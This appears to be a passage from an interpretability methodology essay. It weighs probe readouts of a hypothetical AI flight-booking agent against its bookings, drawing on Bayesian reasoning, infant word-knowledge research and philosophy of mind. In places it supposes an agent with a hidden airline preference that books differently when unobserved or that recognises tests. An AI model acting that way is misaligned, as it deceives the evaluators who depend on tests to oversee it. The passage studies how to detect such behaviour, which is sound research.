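The matrix also misses a dependence that is common with probes. If researchers train the airline probe to predict airline bookings and the speed probe to predict choices of shorter flights, each probe will tend to agree with the bookings it learned from. The correlations on the diagonal will be high and the others can stay low, so the table will look excellent even if neither probe adds any information beyond the bookings.

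### How much a second measure adds

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures the right thing. A probe trained on an agent's choices is closer to the first case, even though hidden states and choices look like very different kinds of data.

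Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the booking agent favours the airline, $B$ the behavioural result and $I$ the internal result. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid B,I)}{P(\neg H \mid B,I)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(I \mid B,H)}{P(I \mid B,\neg H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of the preference before either measurement. The second compares how likely the behaviour is with and without the preference. The third makes the same comparison for the internal result, but only among agents that behaved in the observed way, so it includes only the evidence that the internal result adds to that from the behaviour.

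Suppose an agent is equally likely to have or lack a preference for a particular airline. When a rival airline is slightly cheaper, 80% of agents with the preference still book the favoured airline, compared with 20% of agents without it. Such a booking is 4-to-1 evidence that the agent has the preference, and raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

Next, an independent probe gives high scores to 50% of agents with the preference and 10% of those without it, regardless of what they booked. A high score therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 5. The odds become $4 \times 5 = 20$ to 1, a probability of about 95%.

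If the researchers trained the probe on the same bookings, it will give high scores to most agents that book the favoured airline. It might do so for 88% of those with the preference and 80% of those without it, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. A high score would then raise the probability that an agent has the preference from 80% to only 81%.

| Behaviour | Readout | Probability of the preference |
|---|---|---|
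| 4 to 1 for | None | 80% |
| 4 to 1 for | Independent, 5 to 1 for | 95% |
| 4 to 1 for | Trained on the bookings, 1.1 to 1 for | 81% |
| 4 to 1 against | Independent, 5 to 1 for | 56% |
| 4 to 1 against | Trained on the bookings, 1.1 to 1 for | 22% |

In the fourth row, an agent books the rival airline but gets a high score from the independent probe, and the two results nearly cancel out. If the probe had been trained on the bookings and its disagreements with them were mostly errors, as in the last row, the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the behaviour.

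All these figures assume that the researcher knows how often the probe is wrong, which requires testing it on agents whose preferences are known. If the probe gives high scores to 5 of 10 known agents with the preference and 1 of 10 without it, the estimated ratio is 5 to 1. One more false alarm would halve that ratio, and the 56% would fall to 38%. The probability also depends on the starting odds. If only one agent in 101 has the preference, the same two results in favour, 4 to 1 and 5 to 1, raise the probability that an agent has it to only 17%.

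The calculation also treats the preference as either present or absent, so it leaves out hidden preferences. Suppose that 45% of agents favour the airline openly, 10% favour it but book like agents with no preference, and 45% have no preference. If an agent books the rival and gets a high probe score, the probabilities become 37% for an open preference, 33% for a hidden one and 30% for none. The disagreement has more than tripled the probability of a hidden preference, but a hidden preference is still far from certain.

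Like training, choosing the layer where the readout best matches the bookings makes the two measures less independent. So does anything that affects both at once. For example, an agent that recognises a test may behave differently and have different hidden states, and the readout will then agree with behaviour that occurs only in tests.

### When two standard measures of word knowledge disagree

Developmental psychologists face similar problems when they try to find out which words an infant knows. They commonly ask the infant's caregiver, or show the infant two pictures, name one, and record where the infant looks. Some studies have found that these two measures agree about particular words, but others have not.

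Weaver and Saffran (2025), in *Interrogating Early Word Knowledge*, compared caregivers' reports with infants' looking behaviour in 52 infants aged 18 to 20 months, using eight words such as "ball", "sock" and "crayon". Caregivers reported whether the infant did not know each word, understood it, or both understood and said it, and how confident they were. The infants then did up to 32 trials, in which the researchers measured how much more they looked at the named picture after hearing its name than before.

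The caregivers' reports did not significantly predict where the infants looked, but the averages were in the expected order. Looking at the named picture rose by 14 percentage points for words that infants reportedly said, 8 for those they only understood, and 3 for those they did not know. If there were no relation, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence of a relation, and its lack of statistical significance is not strong evidence against one.

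Weaver and Saffran looked for faults in both measures rather than assuming that either was correct. Their planned analysis of caregivers' confidence found no effect, but they realised that it was the wrong test, since a caregiver can be very sure that a child does *not* know a word. They then tested whether confidence predicted agreement between the two measures. Each extra point of confidence on a 0–100 scale raised the odds of agreement by 1.8%, so 20 extra points would raise them by about 43%. Spending more time with the infant made no difference to agreement.

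Weaver and Saffran also examined whether infants' looking depended on knowing the word for the other picture. An infant who hears "bunny" and sees a rabbit and a sock may look at the rabbit because she knows that the other thing is called a sock. Infants looked more at the named picture when they reportedly knew the word for the other one. When Weaver and Saffran took this into account, caregivers' reports about the named word did predict looking.

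Weaver and Saffran recommend asking caregivers how confident they are about each word, and pairing words of similar difficulty to make it harder for infants to succeed by elimination. They had already paired each word with several others, which makes it easier to separate an infant's knowledge of one word in a pair from knowledge of the other.

The analyses that explained the disagreement were exploratory, so they need confirmation with new infants. Caregivers were also most confident about words that infants said, so the measures may have agreed better on those words partly for reasons unrelated to confidence. Still, the study is a good example for researchers who find that a probe and a model's answers disagree. A model choosing between two answers can also succeed by elimination, and a probe that compares candidates may have learned what marks an answer as wrong.

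### Which measure has authority

Weaver and Saffran could treat both measures as imperfect signs of the same thing. Some philosophers don't treat internal states and behaviour equally, because they think one of them is what makes it true that a system has a belief or a goal.

Chalmers traces this dispute to the 1970s. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how to use them to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson posed a similar problem but allowed only facts about behaviour. For an AI system, researchers can use computational facts, including its weights and hidden states.

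Suppose the booking agent always chooses the cheapest suitable flight in tests, while an independent probe indicates that it favours the airline. Four views about which evidence should take priority lead to different conclusions about this agent.

#### Internal states

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe representationalism, the view that a system has a belief or goal if it has an internal state that carries information, has content that can be true or satisfied, and plays the right role in how the system works. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, while researchers have perfect access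 to a model's internals.

An advocate of internal priority would take the probe's result seriously even if the agent had never booked the airline. Two agents can make the same bookings for different reasons, and the difference may matter later. But we can have access to all of an agent's hidden states without knowing what they represent. The state the probe detects might represent only that a flight belongs to this airline.

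Friedman and Duede raise a related problem with beliefs. People sometimes act on an assumption without believing it, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. The booking agent might treat "the traveller likes this airline" as a working assumption, and a probe could detect this as easily as a belief. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the evidence or raise the stakes and see when the agent drops the assumption. So even if the internal view is right that an internal state is what makes the agent have the belief, researchers still need behavioural tests to establish what role that state plays.

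#### Patterns of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and goals that make the best sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that this view requires patterns in the system's overall behaviour but no particular internal state corresponding to them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then behaved in complex ways that are easy to explain if it wanted the party to happen.

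Goldstein and Lederman (2025) defend a view they call objective interpretationism. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Simon Goldstein compares beliefs and desires to tectonic plates, which exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological data. Likewise, if the data of psychology are behaviour, beliefs and desires exist when the best theory of behaviour includes them. On this view, they can be real even if the system has no structured internal representations.

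A readout is then only a clue to what the booking agent prefers. Whether it favours the airline depends on how it would behave across many situations, including ones nobody has tested. If it would book the airline whenever it thought nobody was checking, the best theory of its behaviour might well include the preference, and the probe would have given an early warning. If no change in circumstances would lead it to favour the airline, it has no such preference, and the probe has detected something else.

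The internal and behavioural views therefore often lead to the same experiments. They differ on systems that would behave identically in every situation but work differently inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in an enormous table. Many people would deny that such a machine thinks, however sensible its replies, and an interpretationist has to explain why they are wrong or add a condition about how the system works.

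Goldstein also thinks that each conversation with a model involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, a probe result from one conversation and a choice from another may not conflict, because they belong to different agents. Researchers should therefore take both measurements in the same conversation before concluding that they disagree.

Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but mainly for methodological reasons. They draw an analogy with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Scientists first studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals were mostly communication from other fish, while prey produced signals that covered less of the body. They then discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.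 Friedman and Duede recommend testing language models with different prompts, instructions, tools and conversation histories. For the booking agent, this could mean letting it book without supervision before training more probes.

#### Both together

Chalmers distinguishes two ways to determine what an internal state represents. One is by the information it carries, such as whether it becomes active when a particular airline appears. The other is by its use, such as whether it leads the agent to book that airline. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly appeal to both.

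Chalmers also separates the content of a state from the system's attitude to it. An agent might represent "the traveller flies with this airline" as a goal, a prediction or a supposition, and a probe that detects only the content can't distinguish between them. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true, so identifying a goal also requires evidence about the system's beliefs and actions. Chalmers thinks probes are better suited to beliefs, because training a probe requires independent information about what the system represents, and this is hard to get for goals.

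A researcher could strengthen the state that the probe detects in the booking agent. If the agent then pays more to book the airline while its estimates of prices and journey times stay the same, this is evidence for a goal. Even so, the state might play little part in the agent's ordinary bookings, as with the preference direction in Gemma. A theory that requires a state both to carry information and to be used still has to specify how much normal use is enough.

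#### Separate abilities for separate tasks

The remaining view is that internal and behavioural measures measure different things. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* describes how the physicist Percy Bridgman identified a concept with the operations used to measure it. In 1927, he wrote that with more than one set of operations we have "more than one concept". On this view, the booking agent can have a "preference in bookings" without a "preference according to the probe", or the reverse.

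(*Operationism again* describes an argument by Grace that psychologists misread Bridgman as thinking that one operation was enough, although he often used several in his own examples.)

Some evidence fits this view. For example, Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias found that children's looking was not associated with how well they searched. Friedman and Duede discuss a weaker version, in which a person's beliefs are fragmented, so different situations elicit different beliefs. In the graded account of infants' knowledge, success also depends on the task, but the differences are explained by the strength of a single representation.

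Caregivers' reports, however, predicted where infants looked once Weaver and Saffran accounted for the other picture. The result needs replication, but it is hard to explain if the two measures involve unrelated kinds of word knowledge. Campbell and Fiske ask only for some convergence between methods and accept that a better theory may later distinguish what each one measures. If every task involved its own unrelated ability, the results of a test would be evidence only about that test. Researchers can find out how far a competence extends beyond a task by testing whether success on that task predicts success on others.

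Someone deciding whether to deploy the booking agent most needs to know what it will do in situations the tests did not cover. The final standard is therefore the agent's behaviour, including behaviour not yet observed. An internal readout deserves most weight when it has correctly predicted how similar agents later behaved, and when the agent's behaviour in tests is a poor guide, for instance because the agent recognises the tests.

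### What to test next

In the table, "success" means that a measure indicates the competence or goal, and "failure" means that it does not. A failed readout is not strong evidence that the competence or goal is absent, as the pupil measurements of ten-month-olds illustrate.

| Internal readout | Behaviour | Live explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The system has the competence or goal and uses it; the probe learned the task or copies the behaviour; something else, such as recognising a test, affects both | Change the suspected common cause and see whether both results persist; then change the internal state and see whether behaviour follows |
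| Success | Failure | An obstacle or suppression masks the competence or goal; the representation is too weak for the task; the system doesn't use the information; the readout detects a correlate | Remove the proposed mask without supplying the answer, and give the same help to a control that lacks the competence or goal; then strengthen the internal state |
| Failure | Success | The readout looks in the wrong place or for the wrong form; the system succeeds by elimination or memorisation; a different goal leads to the same actions | Try the readout on systems known to have the competence or goal; then change the task so that the shortcut fails or the two goals require different actions |
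| Failure | Failure | The competence or goal is absent; both measures are too insensitive; the situation does not call for it, so the system does not activate it | Check both measures on systems known to have the competence or goal; then test in situations that require it |
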